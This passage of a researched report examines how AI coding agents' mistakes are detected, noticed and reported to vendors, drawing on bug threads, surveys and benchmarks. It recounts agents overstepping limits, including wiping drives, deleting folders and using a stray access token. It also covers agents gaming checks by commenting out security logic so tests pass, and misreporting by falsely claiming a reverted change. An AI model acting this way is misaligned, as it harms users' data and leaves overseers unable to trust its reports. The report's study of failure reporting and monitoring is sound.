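Both companies also mention agents that go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic's September announcement refers to "autonomous misbehavior", and Pogorelec reports that the monitoring can help identify agents that go beyond their users' intentions, such as by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. It also wants the broader context to help keep agents within their intended authority.

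A detector built for such cases might have flagged the PocketOS deletion, since the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. It would be less likely to flag the wrong-folder deletion described earlier, because the user had asked for a deletion and the command looks like ordinary work.

The table shows what could happen if a detector did flag that deletion, or if Clio's questions covered it.

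| Monitoring | Who holds the text | Who learns of the deletion | What the model provider could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of retained transcripts | The provider or cloud host | Approved reviewers | The request and the commands |
| Clio | The provider | Nobody learns of the individual case | That similar deletions happen, if there are enough of them |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer | Probably little, unless the customer shares it |
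| Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer, and OpenAI in outline | A category and a severity |
| The customer's exported logs | The customer | The customer | Nothing, unless the customer reports it |

Whether Anthropic is permitted to look for accidents depends partly on what counts as safety. Its June promise allows safety-related uses of retained text, which could reasonably include preventing agents from destroying people's data. The rules for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are stricter and forbid using the text to train models or classifiers. Anthropic would therefore have to develop an accident detector with other data, such as staged accidents or sessions that users had agreed to share.

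It has also become less clear when staff can read a conversation. The June terms let approved reviewers do so at the customer's written request, which would have suited a company that wanted help after an accident. Anthropic's current terms no longer mention such requests. They give an automated flag as one example of what can lead to human review, so there may be others. A customer who wants an investigation might do better to send in the transcript.

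Even with permission, detection would be difficult because serious accidents are presumably rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a serious mistaken deletion, and a detector catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of other sessions. Among a million sessions, it would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 100 sessions, and 44% of alerts would be real. A detector could lower its false-alarm rate by looking for several signs together, such as a command that doesn't match the request, then an attempt to restore files and an angry message from the user.

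Clio would need less change, since an analyst could add a question about whether the agent had destroyed anything by mistake. But the minimum group size would still hide rare failures, and an engineer would learn little about the cause from a broad group such as "unintended file deletion".

The customer-held systems would mainly need a way to send useful evidence back to the provider. An alert is enough for a provider to respond to misuse, for instance by suspending the account, but to fix the cause of an accident, its engineers need to know what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it misunderstood. A customer could send a short report, checked for secrets first, with the versions of the model and harness, the type of tool, a general description of the task and whether anyone recovered the data. OpenAI already lets customers share information to support appeals and abuse investigations,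 so accepting accident reports the same way would be a fairly small change.

Customers may have little reason to report failures through such a route. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm must now staff the alert queue itself. Gogia similarly argues that zero retention moves investigation to the customer without removing it. Once a security team has restored the lost files and restricted the agent's permissions, it has largely solved its own problem, and writing a careful report for the model provider would mostly help other companies.

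## Which failures users notice and why few report them

When neither telemetry nor monitoring detects an agent's mistake, the developer depends on the user to notice the damage, connect it to the agent and report it. Users tend to notice a mistake when something they rely on stops working soon afterwards. Many mistakes have no such visible effect, and the agent may falsely report success. Users who do notice the damage may blame a person or another program.

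### Silent damage

Some mistakes produce no error message and break nothing that the user looks at every day. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of failures that users reported on GitHub, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up infrastructure for a development dataset on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent didn't check how much data there was, what the pricing tiers cost or what the developer already had. It created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, along with app services and storage accounts that duplicated existing ones, and didn't warn the developer about the cost.

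The developer found out six months later, when a $2,400 bill arrived for an environment that should have cost about $30. Almost all of the loss came from one choice, the database, which cost $2,250 over those six months.

By then, Claude Code would also have long since deleted its transcript under the default settings. A developer who wanted to show Anthropic exactly what the agent had done would probably have had only the bill and the Azure resources.

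An unnecessary expense at least shows up on a bill. Al Hasan and Biswas also mention an agent that got past failing tests by commenting out security logic, which turns those lines of code into notes that the computer ignores. The tests then pass and the software runs, so the user may learn of the change only if a colleague reads the code closely or an attacker finds the gap.

### False reports of success

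An agent usually finishes with a summary of what it did. The summary can be wrong even when evidence of the error appears a few lines earlier in the same conversation. People who use an agent to save time have a reason to accept the summary without checking it.

Al Hasan and Biswas quote at length from issue 8549, a bug report from September 2025. A developer was using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live system on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's machines, and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer pointed this out, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, a command that lists changes to the code, showed no changes, but the changes were still there.

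The agent had separately added a code library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare Workers. It didn't, and the production system crashed until the developer rolled back to an earlier version. The developer reported losing several hours to these errors.

This developer already knew something was wrong because the system had failed to start, so the false report mainly delayed the fix. If the forbidden change had affected only a rarely used feature, the developer might have had no reason to doubt the agent's account or to check it by running `git diff` by hand, which would have shown the change in seconds.

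Both cases reached GitHub because the user eventually found the mistake. Failures that stay hidden don't appear in bug reports, so bug reports can't show how common such failures are.

### Blaming a person or another program

Agents generally act through their users' accounts. If an agent deletes a database table with an engineer's credentials, the database log will normally show the engineer's name. A colleague who discovers the loss a week later will ask the engineer, who may have forgotten the session and may conclude that they typed the wrong command themselves.

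Users can also blame other software for an agent's mistake. Suppose an agent upgrades a shared package to get one project running, and three days later a different project stops working. The user looks up the error message, learns that the new version is incompatible and reinstalls the old one. That solves the problem, so the user has little reason to ask who upgraded the package.

Connecting a failure to an agent is harder in a large organisation, where the person investigating may not know that an agent was running. IBM (2026) surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives, and 70% thought teams in their business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. People also blame agents for failures they didn't cause, as in the headline that wrongly attributed the deletion of the Swedish television show to an AI agent.

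### Violations in tasks that succeed

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, gives some idea of how much an agent can do wrong while completing its task. It contains about 7,400 small tasks built around 1,823 functions (self-contained pieces of code) from 115 real GitHub repositories. Depending on the task, the agent has to write a missing function, delete a file, move a function to another file, or run or test a function without making unnecessary changes.

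The benchmark has 11 measures. One is task failure, and the other ten cover behavior such as changing unrelated files or installing software the task didn't need. For seven measures, a program compares the files with the originals or with a reference solution. For the other four, including task failure, a language model evaluates the log of the run.

The researchers tested three open-source agents with three models each, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code rarely failed a task, so its results show the gap between success and good behaviour most clearly.

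| Share of Claude Code's runs | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the task | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Left behind a new file nobody requested | 4.7% | 2.0% | 79.0% |
| Changed an unrelated file | 1.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Deleted a file without being asked | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Changed the computing environment unnecessarily | 9.8% | 11.0% | 28.0% |
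| Used excessive computing resources | 0.0% | 1.5% | 19.0% |

In the file-management tasks, the agent deleted something without being asked in 12% of runs but failed the task in only 2%. In at least 10% of runs, therefore, the agent must have made an unrequested deletion and the judge still considered the task complete. A test of task success would have passed all of these runs, and a user who checked only for the requested change would probably have accepted them too.

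Many of these violations are minor. The 79% consists largely of leftover scripts, which clutter a project but don't damage it, and some deletions may have been sensible tidying, such as removing a file the agent had just emptied. The task-failure figures are less certain than the rest. When three people labelled a sample of 200 runs, the judge's verdict matched the majority's on task completion only 72% of the time, compared with 92.5% for changes to the environment.

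The paper's most striking numbers also need careful interpretation. Its abstract reports "dependency misinterpretation", where the agent didn't read all the files it should have or read more than it needed, in up to 98.5% of cases. That figure comes from an agent called Agno running Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also failed 97.5% of the tasks in that group, so its problems were easy to notice. The abstract also reports unintended changes to users' input in 50.5% of cases. In those tasks, the measure covered only the written description attached to a function, not code that runs.

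The 53% figure for unnecessary changes to the environment is more worrying, because such changes can break other projects later. It comes from the OpenHands agent, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed half of the tasks in that group.

The researchers found that adding written rules to the prompt made little difference. The average rate across all 11 measures went from 12.8% to 13.0% for one agent and from 18.2% to 17.0% for another. Similarly, in issue 8549, an explicit prohibition in capital letters did not stop the agent. Giving each agent a small set of narrower tools chosen for the task, together with the relevant rules, lowered the averages to 6.1% and 12.3%.

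All the models that did the tasks date from 2025, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The tasks are also much shorter than a day's work with a coding agent, and a full day leaves more room for both mistakes and discoveries. Since nobody was relying on these repositories, the benchmark can't show what share of the violations a real user would have noticed.

### The private case for reporting

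A user who has noticed a failure and correctly blamed the agent still has to decide whether to report it. As a rough model, reporting is worthwhile for the user if

*pR + S > T + E + L*

*R* is the value of what the user could still get back, such as lost files or a refund, and *p* is how much a report would raise the chance of getting it back. *S* covers less tangible rewards, such as the satisfaction of complaining or of having done the right thing. On the other side, *T* is the value of the user's time, *E* is embarrassment, and *L* is the expected loss from exposing secrets, worrying customers or creating evidence for a lawsuit.

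The inequality includes the benefit to other users only to the extent that the reporter cares about it. The same problem arises in medicine, where doctors fail to report many of the adverse drug reactions they see.

Suppose an agent deletes $200 worth of a hobbyist's work, which the hobbyist then restores from a backup. Nothing is left to recover, so *R* is zero. Writing a report takes half an hour, which the hobbyist values at $15. If the report has a 1% chance of leading to a fix that spares 1,000 other people a similar loss, the expected benefit to them is $2,000, more than 100 times the cost of writing it. These numbers are invented, but the hobbyist's share of the benefit would be close to zero under almost any others.

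The backup removes the hobbyist's main reason to report the failure, but the failure is just as informative. The agent would have run the same wrong command for the same reason without the backup, and the next person may not have one. Reports are therefore likely to overrepresent failures that caused users large losses, which aren't always the ones that reveal most about the model.

Even half an hour is often a bigger obstacle to reporting than it sounds. A complaint takes a minute to write, but a report with enough detail for an engineer to use takes much longer. The vendor may then ask for more detail, as Cursor did with the suspected session leak. A user may also assume that a company with so many customers has already heard about the problem.

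Embarrassment matters most when the user had auto-run mode on. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users often do. If one of them loses a database, anyone reading the report will probably first ask why they had turned approvals off. The user may well blame themselves too, and so see little reason to report the accident to a vendor.

A transcript is the best evidence of a failure and also the most sensitive, because it can contain source code, customer records and passwords. The user has to send all of it, spend time removing the secrets, or leave it out. Al Hasan and Biswas found that people who file public reports on GitHub frequently omit their exact prompts, for privacy or because of the nature of the project, so they didn't try to infer from the reports what users had meant to ask for. An engineer looking for the cause of a failure would be missing the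 same information.

### Employees and their managers

When an agent loses data at work, the data usually belongs to the employer, who would also receive any refund. The employee is left with the embarrassment, and can face discipline for having ignored a rule about approvals or used an unauthorised tool. An employee who can quietly restore the files before anyone asks therefore has a strong reason to do so.

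Reporting a failure is also easier when users have someone to tell. AI Data Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* describes a 2025 study by BSI, a British standards organisation, based on two polls of more than 850 business leaders. Only 32% of organisations had a process for logging problems or flagging concerns with AI tools, and just 29% had one for managing AI incidents. A third had a standard process for employees to follow when introducing a new AI tool.

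The position may have improved since then. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) cites a BSI study, published in October 2026, in which 47% of businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents. That still leaves more than half without one, and the rise from 29% is only suggestive because the two studies may have surveyed different kinds of firms.

Even if the employee speaks up, a manager must still decide whether to tell the vendor, and the manager has different worries. A report to the vendor may reveal confidential code or show that an agent had access to customers' data. It also creates a written account of the mistake, which a customer's lawyers may later try to obtain. If the employer has already recovered from the accident, its own lawyers may see no reason to take the risk.

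It is often unclear who should decide. For IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. Of these, 98% said their organisation had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when asked who was responsible for bad outcomes from AI agents, their answers varied widely. The most common answer, the chief information or technology officer, accounted for only 17%.

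### What firms know about their own failures

Surveys suggest that firms know of many more failures than the public does. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) states that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year, while 38% had an AI governance programme. In IBM's October survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or most senior managers in the past year.

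These figures cover AI failures in general, and they depend on what each respondent counts as a failure. IBM's description includes agent failures, data exposure, wrong decisions based on AI and security breaches. One executive might count a chatbot's embarrassing reply, another only events that cost money. Only 35% of IBM's respondents said they ran agents in production, so many of the incidents must have involved other kinds of AI, or agents still in trials.

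Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, notes that everyone in the October sample worked at an organisation with at least 1,000 employees, and that IBM sells AI technology and consulting. A large firm has more chances for something to go wrong in a year than a small one, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how often AI fails at a typical business or in any particular system.

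It is better evidence that news of an incident can reach the top of a firm. Of the organisations where this had happened, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist points out that the others may have retrained staff or changed their software instead. The published results do not show how many organisations told the AI's developer, the step that matters for fixing a fault in the model.

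IBM asked about agents specifically in an earlier survey, which covered technology chiefs in 33 geographies and 19 industries in early 2026 and is reported in full in the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026). IBM defined an agent incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct, and the organisations had an average of 54 in the previous year. The executives classed 17% of these, or about nine per organisation, as high severity, meaning that they took more than four hours to contain.

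Of the serious incidents, 37% led to data exposure or a security breach and 33% caused failures that spread from one system to others. The definition is clearer than BSI's or the one in IBM's October survey, but respondents still had to judge what was unintended. It also leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed. The Azure set-up would not have counted until the bill arrived and someone shut the database down. Most of these executives also said they couldn't keep track of what their colleagues were deploying, so the average of 54 may be partly guesswork.

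### Listed companies and their investors

For a publicly traded company, news of a serious failure can also lower the share price and invite lawsuits from investors, so lawyers are likely to review anything the company publishes about it. American public companies have to file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a shorter report when certain important events occur. What they have to disclose depends partly on materiality, which roughly means whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the information important.

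Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often already public AI incidents appeared in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database and kept the 307 they could match to a US-listed company. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure.

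Companies identified only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in their filings. In another 3 cases, the company disclosed a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation, without clearly describing the incident behind it. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same type of technology or harm, and this language matched both in just 84 cases. For the remaining 22, the researchers found nothing related.

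The companies mostly disclosed incidents that had already affected their accounts or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported about $304 million in charges from winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise, its self-driving car business. The companies did not specifically disclose any of the sample's 57 errors by generative AI, the category that includes language models.

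The result holds up well to checking. The researchers read all the relevant filings in full for 40 randomly chosen incidents without a specific disclosure and found nothing their searches had missed. More than three quarters of the incidents involved Alphabet, Meta, Tesla or Microsoft, but the pattern was similar when the companies with the most incidents were excluded. Classifying the disclosures was harder. A second coder disagreed about all three cases coded as disclosing only a legal consequence, and on review the researchers moved one of them into the specific group, which would raise that group's count from 4 to 5.

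None of this shows the companies broke the law. Many of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet, and the United States had no general duty to report AI incidents at the time. The companies were not keeping the incidents secret either, since the press had already covered them. The study shows that securities filings are a poor place to look for AI incidents, including well-known ones. It can't show how companies treat failures unknown to outsiders, which they presumably have even less reason to describe.

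Economic theory suggests that companies report few agent failures partly because investors don't know there is anything to report. Chincholikar and Chawla note that classical models of voluntary disclosure predict that companies have an incentive to reveal information. In these models, investors interpret silence as a sign of bad news, so a company whose news is only slightly bad does better to publish it. But investors can draw that conclusion only if they know the company has something to reveal. When an agent deletes a database inside a private network and the staff restore it overnight, investors see the same silence as if nothing had happened.

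The database that the study drew on held 1,597 records in July 2026, covering AI incidents of every kind and from every year. The answers to IBM's survey of technology chiefs imply about 18,000 serious agent incidents in a single year at the respondents' organisations alone, if each executive spoke for a different organisation. The two sources define incidents very differently, and many of IBM's would not meet the database's standards. But even if the executives overstated the number fivefold, the corrected figure would still be more than twice the number of records in the database.

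### Why some people report anyway

The strongest private reason to report a failure is the hope of getting something back, which also affects who receives the report. Someone who has lost data will first contact whoever might have a copy, and someone with an unexpected bill will contact whoever sent it. Crane appealed to Railway after the PocketOS deletion. The developer with the $2,400 Azure bill would have had to ask Microsoft for a refund, although the agent had chosen the database. The model provider may be the only company able to change how the model behaves, but it often has nothing to offer the user.

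Compensation could encourage more firms to report failures. In IBM's October survey, a third of executives expected that by 2027 they would need legal or contractual terms setting out a vendor's liability when an agent fails. A firm with a claim against its vendor would have a good reason to keep the transcript and send it. It would also have a reason to leave out its own mistakes, such as issuing an access key with far too many permissions, so the vendor might receive more reports but less candid ones.

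Anger can move a user to report a failure despite a good deal of lost time. The report in issue 8549 lists wasted hours, downtime, frustration and a loss of trust, and carefully compares what the agent claimed with what it did. A user is probably angrier when an agent ignores a direct instruction and then misreports what it did than when it makes an honest-looking error of the same size. If so, public bug reports will overrepresent the first kind of failure.

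Professional habits also make programmers more likely to report failures. Many use free software that other people maintain, and they learn early to report bugs clearly so that someone can fix them. They also know where to send a report and what an engineer will want to see. Agents now manage email and make payments for people who have never filed a bug report. If an agent archives the wrong messages, these users may just move them back without reporting the mistake.

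A user who isn't getting an answer from a vendor may get a faster response by complaining where thousands of people will read it, and a public post also warns the vendor's other customers. For most businesses, the drawback is that their own customers will see the post too. PocketOS had less to lose because its customers had already noticed the damage. A company that restores everything before its customers notice can still keep the failure private.

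## Reporting a failure to the vendor

A user reporting an agent's mistake has to choose where to send the report. Some channels give the vendor the full session record but rarely lead to a reply. Others are public, so the user may get an answer but can't safely attach the logs.

### The channels and what they carry

The quickest way to report a failure is usually the feedback command inside the product, which in Claude Code uploads the whole conversation. However, the user has no public thread to follow and may never hear the outcome.

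Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI also have public issue trackers on GitHub. The vendor receives only what the user types or attaches there. Other users can add evidence, though, and the reporter can see when someone closes the issue. Cursor takes user reports on its own forum. A business with an enterprise contract can usually contact its account manager or a support desk instead. It can send logs in confidence, and the vendor has a commercial reason to reply, but other customers are unlikely to hear about the problem.

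Many vendors also have a security address or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI's bounty form, hosted by Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, while a form run by the research organisation MITRE had 53. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, so ordinary users probably don't either.

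| Channel | Evidence the vendor gets | Who reads it | Does the reporter learn the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-product feedback | Often the whole conversation | The vendor's staff or software | Probably not |
| Public issue tracker | Whatever the user posts | Bots, other users and sometimes staff | The issue's status, but not always the reason for it |
| Support forum | The post, and sometimes an ID for finding the session | Other users and sometimes staff | Sometimes |
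| Enterprise account team | Whatever the customer agrees to send | Support staff, and perhaps engineers | Probably |
| Security address or bug bounty | A description and steps to reproduce the flaw | Security staff, or a bounty platform working for the vendor | Usually whether the vendor accepts the report |

### A deleted Documents folder

In *Critical incident*, a 2026 thread on Cursor's forum, Faber_Londono reported that an agent had acted outside its project on a Windows computer, changing system paths, deleting stored credentials, damaging installed programs and deleting the Documents folder, which contained source code. The user had kept Cursor's logs but wouldn't post them in full because they might contain sensitive information. Faber_Londono asked Cursor for a secure way to send them and asked it to review its own records of the session.

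Cursor replied that destructive commands outside the project were "a known issue". Its protection for files outside the project covered the agent's file-editing tools but not terminal commands. A sandbox added protection on macOS, but Windows had no equivalent. Cursor recommended turning off auto-run and linked to three related threads. It gave no date for a change and didn't say where to send the logs.

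The user then posted an example of a command that a person might easily approve, a long chain of file copies with a recursive delete at the end. Cursor explained that a single quoting mistake could make such a delete run in the wrong place, and that folder names with brackets, like those in the example, were especially risky because Windows' two command shells handle them inconsistently. This second reply also gave a private email address for the logs. The thread contains no finding about what happened in this session.

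Cursor therefore gave a general explanation before it had seen the logs. The explanation may well be right, but Cursor could use the logs to check whether this was the familiar quoting problem or something else. The user had also let Cursor choose the model automatically, so the report didn't name one. If the model was partly at fault, Cursor would need to identify it and pass the case on to its provider.

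### A wiped hard drive

Antigravity is Google's agent-based coding tool. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that on 21 July 2026 an Antigravity agent had wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop. The user had told it to stop a download job, delete the working folders created in that session and start again.

The post reads like a formal incident report, with a severity rating and a list of suspected technical failures. In it, the user asked Google to analyse the telemetry from their account and to open a direct channel to discuss compensation. Nobody identifiable as Google staff replied in the thread, although Google may have contacted the user privately. Several commenters blamed the user for giving the agent so much access. One commenter who trains company teams to use AI wrote that they hear many such stories, though most are less catastrophic.

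The telemetry might have shown whether Antigravity asked for confirmation before it deleted everything. According to the first post, it didn't. A later post says that the tool often asks for permission and that users get into the habit of clicking "approve". If Antigravity did ask, Google may need a clearer warning, and if it didn't, the fault may lie in the permission system or its default settings. The user also posted the agent's apology, which attributed the deletion to a misread character in a delete command. Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", that explanation is only a lead until someone checks it against the logs.

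The later post also reports that the user recovered most of the files from cloud copies. The first post had described decades of records as unrecoverable, so a vendor that read only that post would overestimate the loss.

The Cursor and Antigravity cases both involved a recursive delete on Windows, and mangled punctuation may have misdirected the command in each. An engineer who read both threads might suspect a common weakness in how agents write Windows commands. But the threads are on different companies' forums, and neither mentions the other.

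### What staff ask for

Cursor's staff investigated more closely in *Source file deletion*, in which a user running a May 2026 version found that three source files had disappeared. The user could easily restore them from version control but reported the problem anyway. Staff asked whether the agent had run locally or in Cursor's cloud, whether auto-run was on, and what the last prompt had been. They also asked for the Request ID, a code that helps Cursor trace which commands the agent ran.

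The user answered every question. Auto-run was on, and the last prompt had asked for a database search, which had nothing to do with changing files. The agent had suggested that something like `git restore`, a command that returns files to an earlier state, had removed them. Cursor's staff called this "just its own guess, not a log of real actions". They promised to check the trace and post again if they found anything concrete, but the thread contains no further reply from them.

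A user can post a Request ID in public without revealing what was in the session, but the ID is useful only if Cursor kept enough data about that session. Cursor's bug form asks for a "Request ID with privacy disabled", so people who use Privacy Mode may have no useful ID to give.

Sometimes a good description is enough for the vendor to identify the cause of a failure. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, from July 2026, a user asked for a downloadable package of some files. The agent ran a script it had written earlier, which emptied the output folder before filling it. By default, that folder was the user's live collection of notes. The user posted the responsible line of code along with a Request ID. Cursor staff recognised the cause at once. Cursor's checks looked for delete commands but didn't inspect the contents of scripts. The staff reported the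 scenario internally and gave no date for a fix.

The cause here was visible in a file the user still had. When an agent mistypes a command or misunderstands a request, the cause is more likely to be in the transcript, which users are less willing to post.

### Finding 547 failures among 16,586 issues

Public issue trackers contain many reports of this kind, mixed in with far more ordinary complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas, whose study includes the Azure bill and issue 8549, tried to separate the two. They started with 19 AI coding systems and dropped six whose trackers were mostly about interface bugs, local setup errors and similar problems. They collected 16,586 issues from the other 13, which included Claude Code.

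Three language models (versions of Llama, Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1) narrowed these down to 789 candidates. Three people then reviewed the candidates and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no operational impact. That left 547 safety failures, about one for every 30 issues. The researchers also removed duplicate reports.

At two minutes per issue, filtering cut the reading time from about 550 hours to 26. People still had to reject 242 of the 789 candidates, nearly a third, because an angry complaint about a missing feature can look much like a report of real damage. The filter also favored precision over completeness, so it probably missed some incidents that users had described poorly. If even 1% of the 15,797 issues it rejected described real incidents, the study missed about 158 of them.

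The researchers rated each failure on a five-point scale. They rated 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 as high, meaning severe damage that took extensive manual work to repair. Together these 326 cases make up 60% of the total. In trials, the two additional annotators agreed almost perfectly with the first author's labels, so the categories seem clear enough for others to apply.

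The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction, which happened in 221 cases. The agent destroyed code, data or system files in 134 cases, bypassed an access control in 100, and claimed without evidence to have done something in 86. One incident could count in several categories. Users reported data loss in 170 cases and a security breach in 101.

More than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration. If developers used agents for these tasks in about two thirds of sessions, the same pattern would appear even if every task were equally risky. The paper's results section therefore goes too far in claiming that letting an agent change a codebase "significantly increases the likelihood" of a breakdown. As its limitations section acknowledges, the data can't be used to compare the risks of different tasks.

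The study can't give an overall failure rate either, because the number of reports it found depends on four things:

*reports found = sessions × share that fail × share of failures reported × share of reports the filter catches*

The researchers knew only how many failures were reported. The number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 100 in July, which could mean that agents failed more often, that more people used them or that users reported a larger share of the failures. The 60% figure for severe cases probably also overstates how serious a typical failure is, since people are more likely to report large losses.

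Most of the reports also lacked the evidence needed to tell whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault, because public issues rarely include execution traces. The researchers tried to make this distinction for only 15 cases. They attributed nine to the model and six to the software, and treat the result as preliminary.

### Duplicates, closures and response times

By 14 March 2026, users had filed 32,769 issues on Claude Code's tracker, nearly twice as many as in Al Hasan and Biswas's entire collection, and were adding about 2,000 a week. These figures come from azkore (2026), in *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, an analysis that Claude researched and wrote at a pseudonymous user's request. It covers only public activity and is weaker evidence than the academic studies, but it usefully describes how the tracker's bots worked:

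1. A bot using Claude compares each new issue with earlier ones and lists possible duplicates.
2. Another closes the issue three days later unless its author objects.
3. A third closes issues that have been inactive for about four weeks, with some exceptions.
4. A fourth locks closed issues after a week, so nobody can add new evidence.

According to the analysis, bots made an estimated 49% to 71% of all closures, and a bot may close a new report as a duplicate of an older one that is itself closed, locked and still not fixed. Closing duplicates creates another problem for accident reports, because two reports of a deleted folder may look alike but have different causes, and the second may contain the log missing from the first.

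*Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) measured how four projects handled 513 GitHub issues about problems such as unreadable colours and poor screen reader support.

| Tool | Issues | Closed | Marked "completed", among those closed | A maintainer commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | 122 | about 87% | 66.0% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | 263 | about 87% | 11.3% | 4.2% |
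| OpenCode | 57 | 84.2% | 58.3% | 19.3% |
| Codex | 71 | 33.8% | 66.7% | 2.8% |

Copilot and Claude Code had almost the same share of their issues closed, but in very different ways. Automated accounts closed 73.8% of Claude Code issues, and a maintainer visibly took part in fewer than one in 20. Companies may well respond faster to a report of a wiped drive than to one about a hard-to-read font, so these figures are only a rough guide to how they treat accidents. Marking an issue "completed" also doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

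A short median resolution time can also mislead, because a project can achieve one by resolving easy issues quickly and leaving the rest open. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, resolved issues in a median of 0.82 days, compared with 10.84 days for Gemini CLI. But OpenCode had closed only 54% of its issues, leaving 3,965 open, while Gemini CLI had closed 81.8%.

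The maintainers of Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, once closed issues automatically after long periods of inactivity. Next.js' *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* explains that inactivity was a poor test of whether to close an issue, since an old issue might be a real bug that nobody had looked at again. The maintainers then built an agent to research the backlog and used its findings to decide what to close. Open issues fell from 2,244 to 995 in under four weeks. A similar system could help vendors find reports of serious accidents in their issue trackers if they told it to look for them.

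Users can also ask an agent to write the report, which saves time but may not get a faster answer. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed about the same share of reports within 90 days whether or not AI was involved. Reports written with AI help stayed open longer, apparently because maintainers had to do more checking. Reports of problems that AI had discovered tended to get little attention, and maintainers often closed them without a clear verdict.

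### Why security channels fit accidents badly

Security teams often have better procedures for handling reports than support forums do, including private channels and staff who assess each case. But they mostly look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and most accidents involve no attacker.

A participant in the Documents-folder thread seems to have pressed Cursor on this point. Staff replied that the agent had run commands within the permissions the user had given it, so the case differed from classic remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer without the user's involvement. They added that the difference didn't make the damage any less serious.

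Other vendors make a similar distinction. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. Claude Code's "Accept Edits" mode automatically approves some commands within the working folder, including `rm`, which deletes files. If an agent uses `rm` there to delete the wrong file, the permission system has worked as documented, so a security team may see no flaw to fix.

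A version of Anthropic's bug-bounty policy covers a closer case, in which Claude Code runs a command without asking for the required permission. Anthropic welcomed such reports but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if a broader fix under way would cover them. That makes sense for a known software flaw, but a user reporting real damage might get the same answer as a researcher reporting a theoretical risk.

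*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI risks explicitly. Policies usually accepted problems defined by traditional security goals (91%) and often accepted prompt injection (71%), in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. They rarely accepted hallucination (17%), in which a model makes things up. If an agent invents a folder path and then deletes what it finds there, most policies may therefore exclude the fault, even though the user loses data.

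The second difficulty is reproducing the failure. For attacks in which hostile text hijacks an agent, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires the behaviour to occur at least 50% of the time. This is reasonable for a bounty because it filters out flukes. But in the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents repeated the original mistake in at most a third of runs, so a 50% rule would exclude many accidents that had already happened.

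Rarer errors are even harder to reproduce. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in one of every 200 attempts at a task. An investigator who repeats the task 20 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the error, and would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance. Yet if users attempt the task a million times a month, the error will happen about 5,000 times.

Longpre and colleagues describe further problems with applying ordinary vulnerability disclosure to AI. Because models are probabilistic, there is no sharp line between exploited and unexploited systems. Customers often can't see which version of a hosted model they used, and after the vendor changes it, outsiders may be unable to reproduce the original fault.

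### Proposals for a disclosure process for AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system that accepts any AI flaw, including accidents with no attacker. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they settled on a short form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first state whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could misuse the flaw, and their answers determine which further questions appear. The system also screens out reports involving child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

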